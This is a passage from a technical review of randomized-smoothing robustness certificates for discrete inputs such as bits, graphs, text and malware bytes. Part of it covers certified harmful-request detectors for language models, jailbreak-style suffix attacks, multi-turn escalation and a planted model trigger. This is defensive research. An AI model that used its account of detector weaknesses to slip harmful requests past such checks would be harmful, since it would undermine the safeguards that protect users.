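Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once. One version checks the count only when the sample size reaches a power of two, and gives the k-th check a failure probability of ε/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most ε, however long sampling continues. Another version uses a hypothetical gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p equalled the threshold. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000,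 so if the gambler does this, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p does not equal the threshold.

On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, the betting version needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an input was robust at distance 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. The guarantee for each input is equally strong. The method uses only the votes, so it works equally well with discrete noise. It reduces the number of copies only slightly when p is very close to the threshold, and large radii still need large samples.

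### Trading certainty for speed

Recent methods reduce computation further by giving up the guarantee for each individual input. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the label probability from the clean input. It then compares the network's predictions with sampled values on a held-out set and subtracts a safety margin from all later predictions. Certifying a new image takes one run of this network instead of 10,000 runs of the base classifier. Across four image datasets, the share of images correctly classified with a positive certified radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's share.

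The main comparison uses a confidence level of only 75% for both methods. For the second network, this level is an average over inputs, so up to a quarter of all inputs may receive an overstated label probability. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out ones, but altered inputs may not. Because the second network needs training data from the compute-heavy procedure, the method saves computation only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

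The proxy certificate in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* allows for altered inputs. The proxy approves an input if the network's score for the predicted label on a single noisy copy exceeds a cutoff. The paper sets this cutoff by running the full certificate on a few hundred clean, unlabelled inputs. The cutoff must be high enough that the proxy rarely approves inputs that fail the full certificate, since only those inputs can produce a false approval.

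An adversary could raise that approval rate by altering the input, but the smoothing bound limits the increase. To keep false approvals under attack below 5% at a Gaussian distance of 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the rate on clean inputs must stay below 2.7%. For bits at β = 0.2, the permitted clean rate would shrink by a factor of four with each bit the adversary flips, to 0.08% at three flips. Verifying a rate that low takes more than a thousand calibration inputs, so the basic method suits small radii. On ImageNet, the proxy certified 56.1% of images at distance 0.14 and 29.0% at distance 0.5, where full sampling still certified 54.7%.

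Like ordinary smoothing, the proxy certificate covers every alteration within the stated radius and requires no knowledge of the network's internals. But its 5% limit applies to false approvals as an average over all inputs, not as a share of approvals. In a test on news articles with up to five inserted tokens, the proxy approved 4.5% of inputs, so the guarantee would hold even if every approval were false. The error rate can also exceed 5% for rare classes, and an adversary who can choose which clean inputs reach the system could concentrate on those classes.

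A more cautious method runs the full certificate on every input the proxy rejects. On ImageNet at distance 0.14, this certified 72.4% of images with an average of 829 calls instead of 2,000. Inputs that the proxy approves still have only the average guarantee.

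## How tight is the bound, and what would tighten it?

The bound ρ(p) used in every certificate so far is black-box tight, meaning that no one can prove a higher bound knowing only p and the noise distribution. The proof treats the greedy algorithm's output as a classifier.

The greedy algorithm accepts a share between 0 and 1 of each region, so its output is a permissible classifier, h*. This classifier's label probability is exactly p at the clean input x and exactly ρ(p) at the perturbed input $\tilde x$.

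Suppose a method uses p and the noise distribution to guarantee a label probability of at least b at $\tilde x$, where b > ρ(p). It must give the same guarantee for h*, which has the same p and the same noise. But the label probability of h* at $\tilde x$ is only ρ(p), so the guarantee is false. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* gives the same argument and concludes that only further assumptions about the base classifier can strengthen the bound.

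A reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues stated that, for any perturbation outside the certified radius, some base classifier with the same p fails.

### What exhaustive search found

A tight bound can still be far from a particular network's true robustness. Lee and colleagues measured this gap on black-and-white images of digits by checking every possible change to one or two pixels.

| Changed pixels | Correct and robust, by exhaustive search | Certified | Difference |
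|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 92.1% | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 92.6% | 77.4% | 15.2 points |

The certificate fails to certify about one in 29 robust images at a radius of one pixel and about one in six at a radius of two. Lee and colleagues call it reasonably tight at one pixel and too pessimistic at two.

The gap arises because the worst classifier for one pair of pixels is robust to changes in almost any other pair. The worst classifier from the earlier example, with β = 0.2 and p = 0.95, reacts to two particular pixels. Flipping both lowers its label probability from 0.95 to 0.35. Flipping one of them and some third pixel lowers it to 0.82, and flipping two unrelated pixels leaves it at 0.95. Only one of the 306,936 two-pixel attacks succeeds, but the certificate must allow for it because we can't tell from p which pixels matter.

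The votes themselves contain more information than p. Suppose we record which pixels the noise flipped in each copy. Let $p_{\text{flip}}$ be the share of votes for y among copies in which the noise flipped a given pixel, and $p_{\text{keep}}$ the share among the other copies. If an adversary flips that pixel, the label probability becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{flip}} + \beta\,p_{\text{keep}}.$$

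With β = 0.2 and 100,000 copies, any given pixel is flipped in about 20,000 of them, enough to estimate the effect of every one-pixel attack without running the network again. But any given set of five pixels is flipped in only about 32 copies, and there are 2.4 trillion such sets, so the extra information is useful only at small radii.

### If the worst classifier never occurs

The bound is tight because a network can attain it, but only one that uses two pixels and ignores the other 782. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a network, so we may learn little from the bound's tightness about how close it is for real ones. The exhaustive search supports this concern for accuracy, since at two pixels the certified accuracy is not close to the true robust accuracy.

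Knowing that the bound is tight still helps researchers decide where to look for improvements. A better calculation from the same p was enough to tighten the certificates based on the KL divergence, but no such calculation can improve ρ(p). Certifying a larger radius requires raising p, changing the noise or learning more about the model.

The worst-case classifier can also be realistic. A supplier may have planted a trigger in a model, so that two particular pixel values together switch its answer. At β = 0.2, the noise produces both values in 4% of the copies of a clean image, so an otherwise perfect model has p = 0.96. This is below the 0.96875 needed to certify two flips, so the certificate correctly stops at radius 1. A less strict rule, based on how networks usually behave, could wrongly certify radius 2. Users who can't inspect a model need a bound that allows for such triggers.

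### The runner-up label

When there are more than two labels, the cheapest additional information is the label probability q of the strongest rival. The adversary succeeds only if the rival overtakes y, so Bojchevski and colleagues minimise the difference between the two label probabilities at the perturbed input. With $h_i$ and $t_i$ as the shares of region i that go to y and to the rival, the problem is

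$$\min_{h,t}\ \sum_i (h_i - t_i)\,\tilde\mu_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i h_i\mu_i = p,\quad \sum_i t_i\mu_i = q,\quad 0\le h_i,t_i\le 1.$$

The greedy algorithm now runs from both ends of the list, filling y's share from the highest likelihood ratios and the rival's from the lowest. Since p + q is at most 1, the two shares never overlap, so a single classifier can attain both extremes. The bound is therefore tight given p and q. If the minimum is positive, y stays ahead of every rival.

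This calculation must include some regions that the one-label certificate can omit. Under deletion-only noise, for example, the clean input never produces a copy that contains an added link. The worst-case classifier assigns all such copies to the rival label, so the rival's probability on the perturbed input can rise without using any of its probability mass on the clean input.

In practice, p and q are both estimated from samples, so a valid certificate needs a lower bound on p and an upper bound on the probability of every rival label, all holding at once. Bojchevski and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of labels, and calculate a separate Clopper-Pearson bound for each label. With ten labels and an overall failure probability of 0.1%, each bound may fail with probability 0.01%.

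Suppose that 96,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a digit receive the label y and 1,500 receive the strongest rival label. At β = 0.2, the one-label certificate's lower bound on p is about 0.958, which is high enough to certify one flip but not two. When the rival is bounded as well, the corrected lower bound for y is slightly below 0.958 and the upper bound for the rival is about 0.0165. After two flips, the probability of y is still at least 0.36 and the rival's is at most 0.26, so the certified radius rises from 1 to 2.

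The correction can also reduce the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the label y, the one-label certificate allows for 69 errors in a million and certifies nine flips. With ten labels, the corrected bound allows for 92 errors in a million. The rival label might receive all of them, so knowing q doesn't help, and the certificate covers only seven flips. Bojchevski and colleagues still found the two-label certificate better in most of their experiments. Running both and keeping the larger radius lowers the confidence, because either certificate might fail.

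### Yes-or-no classifiers

The minimum that defines ρ(p) includes classifiers that answer at random, but ordinary networks are deterministic. Excluding the random classifiers can raise the bound but not lower it. It also turns the fractional knapsack problem into a 0-1 knapsack problem, where each item must be taken whole or left out.

A two-pixel image shows how much could be gained. At β = 0.2, it has four possible noisy copies, with probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 before any attack. The adversary in this example flips both pixels.

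| Label probability is at least | Lower bound for any classifier | Lower bound for yes-or-no classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.97 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last row follows because no selection of the four copies has a clean mass between 0.96 and 1. A yes-or-no classifier that accepts copies with a total clean mass of at least 0.97 must therefore accept all four, so no attack can change its answer. The condition is "at least" because a lower bound estimated from samples rarely equals the clean mass of any selection.

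*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* solves the 0-1 problem by dynamic programming. The algorithm takes the noisy copies one at a time and keeps a table of every clean mass that some selection can reach, with the lowest perturbed mass for each. Its running time grows with the number of copies times the number of reachable masses. Two pixels give four copies and twelve reachable masses, but a 784-pixel digit gives $2^{784}$ copies. The paper states that the numbers of copies and reachable masses can both be exponential, and it uses the fractional bound for all its reported certificates.

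For large inputs, the extra work would gain almost nothing. Run the greedy algorithm on individual copies instead of regions. It accepts whole copies until it reaches one last copy, a, which it accepts only in part. Now accept a in full. The result is a yes-or-no classifier with a label probability of at least p, and its perturbed mass exceeds ρ(p) by at most the perturbed mass of a. If $\rho_{01}(p)$ is the yes-or-no bound, then

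$$\rho(p) \le \rho_{01}(p) \le \rho(p) + \tilde\mu(a).$$

For a 784-pixel digit at β = 0.2, no single noisy copy has a probability above $0.8^{784}$, or about $10^{-76}$, so assuming a deterministic base classifier can't raise the bound by more than that. A real gain is possible for short inputs under light noise. For example, if masking hides each word of a ten-word message with probability 0.1, the unmasked message alone has a probability of about 0.35. The assumption fails for any base classifier with a random step of its own, such as one that repairs the noisy text by sampling.

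### Decision trees

Restricting the type of model can help much more. A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time and branching left or right on each result until it reaches a leaf. Lee and colleagues studied trees with binary features, each used at most once per tree, and could calculate the exact worst attack without sampling or considering a hypothetical classifier.

Suppose a node sends an input to the right if the bit it tests is 1. Under bit-flip noise, a noisy copy goes right with probability w, which is 1 − β if the clean bit is 1 and β if it is 0. The label probability at the node is w times that of the right subtree plus (1 − w) times that of the left subtree. Computing this from the leaves upwards gives the exact p at the root.

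If the adversary changes the bit, w and 1 − w trade places at that node and nothing else changes, because no other node uses the bit. The adversary can therefore divide the budget between the two subtrees, whose features are all different. Let $A_i(s)$ be the lowest label probability at node i after at most s changes, and let R and L be its right and left subtrees. Then

$$A_i(s) = \min\begin{cases}\displaystyle\min_{0\le t\le s}\ \big[\,w\,A_R(t) + (1-w)\,A_L(s-t)\,\big]\\[4pt] \displaystyle\min_{0\le t\le s-1}\big[\,(1-w)\,A_R(t) + w\,A_L(s-1-t)\,\big].\end{cases}$$

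The upper line is the case where the node's own bit stays the same, and the lower line is the case where it is flipped, which uses one change from the budget. At a leaf, the value is the stored probability of the label, whatever the budget.

For example, suppose the root tests bit 1. If it is 0, the tree returns y with probability 0.7. If it is 1, the tree tests bit 2 and returns y with probability 1 if that bit is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0. At β = 0.2, an input with both bits set to 1 has p = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. Changing bit 1 lowers this to 0.74, changing bit 2 lowers it to 0.62, and changing both lowers it to 0.68. The tree uses no other bits, so the prediction is safe against any number of changes. The black-box bound for a single change, computed from p = 0.86 alone, is 0.44, which is too low to certify the prediction against even that change.

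Lee and colleagues tested such trees on Bace, a dataset of molecules that each have one of two labels, describing each molecule by a 1,024-bit fingerprint. On the training molecules, the exact lowest label probability exceeded the black-box bound by an average of 0.358 for one changed bit and 0.402 for two. Either difference is large enough to decide many certificates. In the same experiment, changing one bit could always push an unsmoothed tree from one extreme score to the other, and the smoothed tree was consistently more robust.

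The drawback is the restriction on the tree. Ordinary trees often test the same feature in several branches, so one change can affect several nodes and the budget no longer divides neatly among them. Two reviewers of the paper by Lee and colleagues doubted how widely the result would apply. One thought it too specialised. The other pointed out that smoothing is attractive mainly because it works for large neural networks, and that there may be better ways to certify trees.

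### Invariances

Some models ignore certain transformations by design. For example, a model that recognises objects from a laser scan, which is a cloud of points in space, may return the same label however the cloud is rotated. Schuchardt and Günnemann combined knowledge of which transformations a model ignores with Gaussian smoothing in two ways.

The simpler method does not change the worst-case calculation. If some rotation moves the perturbed input into the certified ball, the perturbed input must have the same label as the original. This requires the smoothed classifier to share the base classifier's invariance, which has been proved for Gaussian noise with rotations, reflections, translations and reordering of the points. The stronger method takes the minimum over invariant classifiers only, which gives the best bound anyone can derive from p and the invariance.

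The two methods give identical certificates for translations, but for rotations the restricted minimum is strictly better in theory. In one constructed case with p = 0.8, it certified a distance of 0.73 instead of 0.40, but the point cloud was tiny compared with the noise. On two standard datasets, with small perturbations plus rotations of up to 10 degrees, ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing beyond 2 degrees, while both new methods were nearly unaffected by the angle. On these datasets, the restricted minimum was never the only method that could certify a sample.

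These results concern continuous inputs, but the restricted minimum can matter more for bits. Suppose a filter runs ten yes-or-no checks on a message and uses only the number that are positive. All ten are negative for the clean message, the noise flips each result with probability 0.2, and p is 0.95. The number of positives in a noisy copy follows a binomial distribution, and changing r results in the clean message shifts that distribution upwards. Applying the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the eleven possible counts gives bounds of 0.90, 0.81, 0.66 and 0.48 for one, two, three and four changes. The ordinary bounds for one and two changes are 0.80 and 0.35, so using the invariance raises the certified radius from 1 to 3. The ordinary bounds are lower because the output of the worst black-box classifier depends on which checks are positive, not just on how many.

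Graphs have a weaker symmetry, in that the output of a model that classifies whole graphs should not depend on how we number the nodes. If two unlinked nodes have six neighbours each and none in common, swapping their numbers changes 24 entries in the list of links but leaves the graph the same. The simpler method extends to this case when the noise treats all pairs of nodes alike. The certificate then covers every graph that some renumbering brings within the certified radius, but it does not cover a larger number of real link changes. Schuchardt and Günnemann did not address this symmetry or derive a tight certificate for any permutations.

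### Smoothness

Schuchardt and Günnemann mention two earlier methods that use information about a classifier's gradients to tighten smoothing certificates. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests a Lipschitz condition, a fixed limit on how fast the output can change, as future work. A classifier has no gradients with respect to discrete inputs, but one can limit how much its output changes per altered feature.

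Suppose the base classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and changing one bit of any input moves the score by at most L. The smoothed classifier averages these scores. To compare the clean and perturbed inputs, generate their noisy copies together, with identical values at every undisputed bit. At each disputed bit, one can arrange the noise so that the two copies agree with probability 2β. They then differ in r(1 − 2β) bits on average, so the average score falls by at most

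$$L\,r\,(1-2\beta).$$

With L = 0.05, β = 0.2 and an average score of p = 0.95, each changed bit lowers the score by at most 0.03, so the score stays above one half for up to 14 changes. The certified radius computed from p alone is 1.

The assumption is useless for a classifier that returns only yes or no. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere, so L is 1 and the bound after one change is 0.35, while the lemma gives 0.80. Even when the classifier returns scores, someone must prove the value of L from the model's weights, which gives up the advantage of treating the model as a black box.

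A small L is plausible when a score combines many minor contributions, such as an average over hundreds of neighbours in a dense graph. It is less plausible for a sparse citation network, or for a sentence, where adding "not" should change the answer. For ordered values such as pixel brightness, it is natural to limit how much the score can change per step of brightness. But an adversary with a Hamming budget can change a pixel from 0 to 255, so the limit for one changed pixel must cover 255 steps.

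## How much can be certified for text, and what does Hamming distance miss?

An adversary who may change one word of a film review can replace "good" with "fine", but also with "dreadful". A classifier that keeps its answer after the second change is wrong. The earliest smoothing certificate for text avoided this problem by restricting the adversary to synonyms. Later certificates allow any replacement but cover only a few changes.

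### Synonym swaps

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, let the adversary swap every word of a text at once, but only for synonyms from a fixed table. Their noise replaces each word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. Two synonyms have similar sets. If they share a fraction q of their members, then a fraction q of the noisy copies could have come from either word with equal probability. As with uniform noise on a single number, the label probability can fall by at most the rest, 1 − q. When the adversary swaps several words, the fractions multiply:

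$$\rho(p) = \max\Big\{0,\ p - \Big(1 - \prod_k q_k\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here k runs over the swapped words, and $q_k$ is the smallest overlap between the set of word k and the set of any of its synonyms. Suppose a review's label has probability p = 0.95, three of its words have overlaps of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, and every other word has an overlap of 1. Swapping all the words can lower the label probability by at most 0.316, to 0.634, so the label does not change.

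Ye and colleagues produce overlaps of exactly 1 by design. They link words through chains of synonyms, and all the words in a linked group share one set if the group has no more than 100 members. Swapping one member for another then has no effect on the noisy copies, so the certificate can cover every word at once. Larger sets bring more words into such groups but add more noise. On film reviews, a small convolutional network reached 88.5% accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy with sets of up to 20 words, 88.1% and 81.2% with sets of up to 100, and 67.5% and 65.1% with sets of up to 1,000.

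With BERT as the base classifier, certified accuracy reached 87.35%, whereas a known attack had cut an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. But the guarantee covers only word swaps listed in the defender's table. Real attackers may use a larger table, generate substitutes with a language model, or misspell words in ways people can still read.

### Any word at all

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a table by applying Levine and Feizi's masking to words. They hide all but a fixed number of words, and the certificate covers any replacement for a word, including a misspelling. For more than half of the texts in each dataset, they reported certificates against five changed words in AG News (short news items sorted by topic) and two in SST2 (sentences from film reviews).

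Levine and Feizi's bound subtracts Δ, the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word. Zeng and colleagues subtract only bΔ, where b is the fraction of those copies that the base classifier labelled y before the attack. Their bound is valid if b is exact, but b depends on which words the adversary changes. They approximate b by p, as does *MaskPure* (2024), which builds on their method.

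The approximation can fail for the words that matter most. Suppose each copy of a ten-word text shows three words. The base classifier is always right when a certain word is visible and right 70% of the time when it is hidden, so p is 0.79. The approximate bound for one change is 0.79 − 0.79 × 0.3 = 0.553, which is above 0.5, so the text is certified. But if the adversary replaces that word with one that always misleads the classifier, the label probability falls to 0.49. Levine and Feizi's bound is 0.49, so the text is correctly left uncertified.

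For a 38-word news item with four words visible, the strict bound requires p above 0.946 to certify five changes, while the approximation requires 0.902. Some published radii are impossible under either rule. *MaskPure* lists a median radius of 1 for Zeng and colleagues' method with 40% of words masked. At that rate, a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, so no certificate with a threshold of one half can certify even one change.

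### Safety detectors

More recent work tries to stop language models from answering harmful requests. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, alters random characters in a prompt and takes a vote over the model's replies. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates decline gradually, and replaced the assumption with a failure probability estimated from known attacks. The new guarantee would not cover a new attack that is more likely than those to succeed after its characters are changed.

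*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certifies a detector with the Neyman-Pearson bound, so it makes no assumption about the attack. The detector is a general language model instructed to label each request safe or unsafe in one word. The noise changes each token with probability 0.1. Another model, which counts as part of the base classifier, repairs the text before the detector reads it.

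The tests used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with a million noisy copies of each. In total, they took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics cards. The table gives the mean certified radius for models released in 2023 and 2024. The last row is an estimate of how many changes a request can undergo before it stops being harmful.

| Detector | Replaced tokens | Masked tokens | Replaced characters |
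|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Estimated limit | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

On average, the GPT-4o detector therefore keeps flagging a harmful request after any two token substitutions. The figure in the character column is higher, but characters are smaller units than tokens, and 3.84 characters may not be enough to cover the replacement of one word.

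### The price of a low threshold

These radii hold at a decision threshold of τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which means the smoothed detector flags a request if more than about one in 21,700 noisy copies is classified as unsafe. With masking at β = 0.1, the bound is at most $0.1^r$, so a threshold of one half would certify nothing. Heavier noise would raise this bound, but it corrupts short requests too much. For Llama-3-8B with replaced tokens, the mean radius fell from 1.54 at β = 0.1 to 0.66 at β = 0.5.

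The next table shows the effect of raising τ, averaged over the Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o detectors.

| Threshold τ | Mean radius, masking | Mean radius, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At τ = 0.1, no request keeps a certificate against even one change. Each step down the table rules out one more radius for masking (four changes at τ = 0.0001, three at 0.001, and so on). The size of the drops implies that the detectors certified only about a quarter of the 150 request-detector pairs to four tokens and most of the others to just one, so the mean of 1.64 is a poor description of almost every individual request.

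The threshold τ comes from a test on harmless prompts. If a detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a harmless prompt, its true flag rate is below 4.6 in 100,000 with 99% confidence, so a threshold at that level clears the prompt. The test produced no false alarms, but the same prompts were used to choose the threshold, so there is no independent estimate of the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

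The smoothed detector will probably raise some false alarms. For example, masking hides "weeds" in 10% of the copies of "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" If the repair model fills the gap with something alarming in one of every 2,000 of those copies, the smoothed detector flags the question. Instructing the detector to call unclear requests safe reduces this risk. Running the detector also takes a lot of computation, since clearing a single harmless message with the same confidence requires about 100,000 noisy copies.

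A threshold this low makes sense only for a detector, which can flag an input based on a small fraction of the votes. If the same certificate were applied to a language model's own replies, it would guarantee only that a reply is harmless with a probability of at least 0.0046%.

### What the padded-suffix radius covers

Many attacks append a string of odd-looking tokens to an unchanged request. For this setting the paper reports a mean radius of 6.41 for Llama-3-8B with replaced tokens. The system keeps the first ten tokens of the prompt fixed, appends 20 repetitions of a padding string, and applies noise with β = 0.25 to the rest of the prompt and the padding. The certificate covers token substitutions in the noised region, but not changes to the first ten tokens or any insertions or deletions. Appending six tokens to an unpadded prompt is an insertion, so a radius of 6 does not by itself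 cover that attack.

The larger radius comes mostly from the settings. The padding carries no information and the opening tokens stay intact, so the detector can tolerate heavier noise. With masking, τ alone caps the radius at 4, 7 and 14 for β = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and the measured means were 3.87, 6.57 and 12.35. At β = 1, the noise destroys everything after the tenth token and the radius becomes infinite. But if someone appends "Do not answer this" to a harmful request, a reader may reasonably consider the result harmless, and an infinite radius would guarantee the detector still flags it.

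### Limits set by meaning and by noise

A harmful request usually depends on a few key tokens, such as an action and its target. Let κ be the smallest number of tokens whose removal makes the request harmless. A detector that agrees with a human judge can be robust to at most κ − 1 changes. The researchers estimated κ for each of the 50 requests without independent annotators, and this limit averaged 2.12. The GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is therefore close to the largest radius anyone should want on these short requests.

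A detector's radius can exceed the limit set by meaning if its labels differ from the judge's, but the excess is a defect. When GPT-4o repaired the masked text for the Llama-3-8B detector, the mean radius rose to 2.76. GPT-4o can infer a harmful request from context even when the harmful words are gone, so the detector may keep flagging text that has become harmless.

The noise sets a separate limit, because it sometimes changes all κ key tokens by itself. This happens with probability $\beta^\kappa$, and if the detector flags none of those copies, then

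$$p \le 1 - \beta^\kappa.$$

With κ = 2 and β = 0.1, p is at most 0.99, just below the 0.99005 needed to certify two changes with masking. The certified radius is therefore at most 1, which is also the limit set by meaning.

The two limits differ for longer requests. The paper repeated each request up to five times, which multiplies the number of key tokens an attacker must remove. The table shows mean radii for Llama-3-8B with replaced tokens at β = 0.25.

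| Times the request appears | Certified radius | Limit from noise | Limit from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

The gap between the two limits grows from 0.02 to 6.64, while the certified radius stays within 1.4 of the limit from noise. A better detector could therefore recover only a small part of the loss. A likely cause of the growing gap is that the noise is too light to hide many changes. When eight tokens have been altered, noise at β = 0.25 changes all of them in only 0.0015% of noisy copies, which is below τ. The certified radii support this explanation. For a single request, the lighter noise (β = 0.1) gave a larger radius than the heavier noise (β = 0.25), 1.54 against 1.06. For three repetitions, the heavier noise gave the larger radius, 5.34 against 3.82. The paper instead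 attributes the growing gap to noise destroying more information in longer prompts, but repetition makes it less likely that the noise removes every copy of the key words. Repeated requests are an artificial test, however, and natural long prompts may behave differently.

### Insertions and deletions

Hamming distance is defined only for texts of equal length. If the shorter text is padded, adding one word at the start shifts every later word, so nearly every position counts as changed. A certificate for substitutions therefore doesn't cover inserted words. Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) accounts for them by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

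*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certified robustness under edit distance, using noise that deletes each element with probability β and closes the gaps. Huang, Marchant and colleagues couldn't apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma directly, because the same noisy copy can arise in several ways. For example, "the bad" can come from "the good and the bad" by keeping either "the". They instead used the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of elements that appears in the same order in both the original and edited inputs.

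Suppose the adversary deletes $r_d$ words, inserts $r_a$ and substitutes $r_s$. The clean text then has $r_d + r_s$ words outside the common subsequence, and the noise deletes all of them with probability $\beta^{r_d+r_s}$. Even if the base classifier returned y on every other copy, at least $p - (1 - \beta^{r_d+r_s})$ of the label probability must come from copies that contain only common words. The perturbed text produces the same copies in the same proportions, but with total probability $\beta^{r_a+r_s}$. Rescaling gives

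$$\rho(p) \ge \beta^{\,r_a-r_d}\left(p - 1 + \beta^{\,r_d+r_s}\right).$$

Without substitutions, this is the formula for deletion-only noise on graphs. It is valid but not tight, because it omits every other copy of the perturbed text for which the base classifier might return y.

For a budget of r edits of any kind, the lowest value is $p - 1 + \beta^r$, which occurs when every edit is a substitution. This equals the masking bound. At the same p and β, random deletion therefore certifies as many edits as masking does, and those edits may include insertions and deletions. If the adversary can make only one kind of edit, the number certified depends on the kind. With β = 0.9, p = 0.95 and a threshold of one half, the certificate covers five edits of any kind, six if all are insertions, or 21 if all are deletions.

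Huang and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that detects malicious software from a file's raw bytes. At β = 0.995, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the unsmoothed network. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, and the maximum possible at that β is 138. A radius of 128 bytes around a 10-kilobyte file covers more than $10^{606}$ other files, but 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of the median file. Lowering the threshold for the malicious label raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. That radius requires a threshold of at most about 5%, which is far less extreme than the threshold for the language-model detectors.

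The same group applied the method to text in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) and compared it with random masking. The table gives the median radius and the median number of texts inside the certified region.

| Dataset | Average words | Masking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 2 words, $10^{12.3}$ texts | 2 edits, $10^{12.7}$ texts |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 2 words, $10^{14.0}$ texts | 2 edits, $10^{14.5}$ texts |
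| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 6 words, $10^{37.5}$ texts | 6 edits, $10^{38.7}$ texts |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 6 words, $10^{34.5}$ texts | 6 edits, $10^{37.9}$ texts |
| SatNews (satire) | 385 | 7 words, $10^{47.1}$ texts | 8 edits, $10^{54.8}$ texts |

Deletion covers more texts on every dataset and is more accurate on all but AG News, which has the shortest texts. Film reviews and spam emails are about the same length, but the radius for spam is three times as large. This may be because many words in an email suggest spam, while one "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. An earlier method, Text-CRS, also aimed to certify robustness to insertions, deletions and reordering, but Huang and colleagues calculated that its certificates, measured in edit distance, cover no edits for texts longer than two words.

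*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of words from longer texts, because they can spare more. This makes the proof harder, since an adversary who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate. The proof therefore groups the noisy copies by the number of words that remain and fills a knapsack from the groups in order of likelihood ratio. The median number of certified texts rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about five more edits, because each certified edit in the table above accounts for about six or seven orders of magnitude.

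### Paraphrase and unequal changes

Edit distance still counts changes to words, not changes in meaning. "I found the film boring" is four edits from "The film bored me" and expresses the same opinion. "The film never bored me" is only one edit away and expresses the opposite. A classifier certified against one edit on "The film bored me" must therefore be wrong about one of the last two sentences, while a certificate against three edits would still miss the paraphrase. Huang and colleagues make the same point about Hamming distance with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". Restricting the adversary to synonyms prevents reversed meanings but leaves paraphrases uncovered.

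Both distances also treat all changes as equally easy. *SAFER* is more flexible because the amount of overlap between sets varies by word, so an adversary with a limited number of swaps does the most damage by changing the words whose sets overlap least. In malware, an attacker is more likely to replace a whole machine instruction than a single byte. *RS-Del* can treat each instruction as one element, so replacing it counts as one edit regardless of its length in bytes. With language-model tokens, one keystroke may count as several token changes, because an extra space can change how the software divides a text into tokens.

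A better design might add less noise to important words and more to the rest. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests this but leaves certifying it as an open problem. The difficulty is similar to the one in *AdaptDel*. If the noise depends on the text, an adversary who changes the text also changes the noise.

An attacker can also spread a request over a conversation, starting with harmless questions and escalating. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that the earlier certificates, from *SAFER* to the detector bounds, apply only to single messages.

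### Does certification imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may offer more "security theater" than protection, mainly because an adversarial input can have a certificate too. Suppose a sender rewrites ten words of a spam message, and the filter labels the result harmless with a certified radius of 3. The certificate is valid even though the label is wrong. Researchers can spot this error because they know the true labels of their test inputs, but a filter's operator doesn't know the true labels of incoming messages.

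Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within the certified distance can't change the label. But in the example, the sender made ten changes and the certificate covered only three, and the operator has no reason to believe that senders will stop at three. That belief is more plausible where each edit is hard to make, as in malware, which has to keep working after every change. Yet when Huang and colleagues tested six published malware attacks without limiting the number of edits, four produced files well outside the certified distance.

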